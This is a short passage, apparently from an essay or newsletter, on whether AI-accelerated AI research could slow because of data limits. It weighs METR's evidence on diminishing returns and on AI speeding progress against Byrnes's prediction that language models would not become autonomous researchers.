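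The paper describes data as a possible reason for the loop to weaken. Filtering pretraining text looks like a one-time gain, but laboratories may be able to keep expanding post-training data and automate more of the work. The team observes that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good environments, and that AI could help design them. METR found no strong diminishing returns so far, according to Zvi, but its evidence came mainly from easily graded tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how fast AI will improve at work that people still have to judge.

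This evidence bears on Byrnes's view of language models, but it doesn't test his prediction of a new learning algorithm. He expected language models to remain ordinary productivity tools for researchers, like search engines or programming software. If METR is right that AI caused most of a near doubling in the pace of progress, they are already much more useful than that. But CNA also reports METR's caution that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own, which is consistent with Byrnes's claim that language models would never become autonomous researchers.
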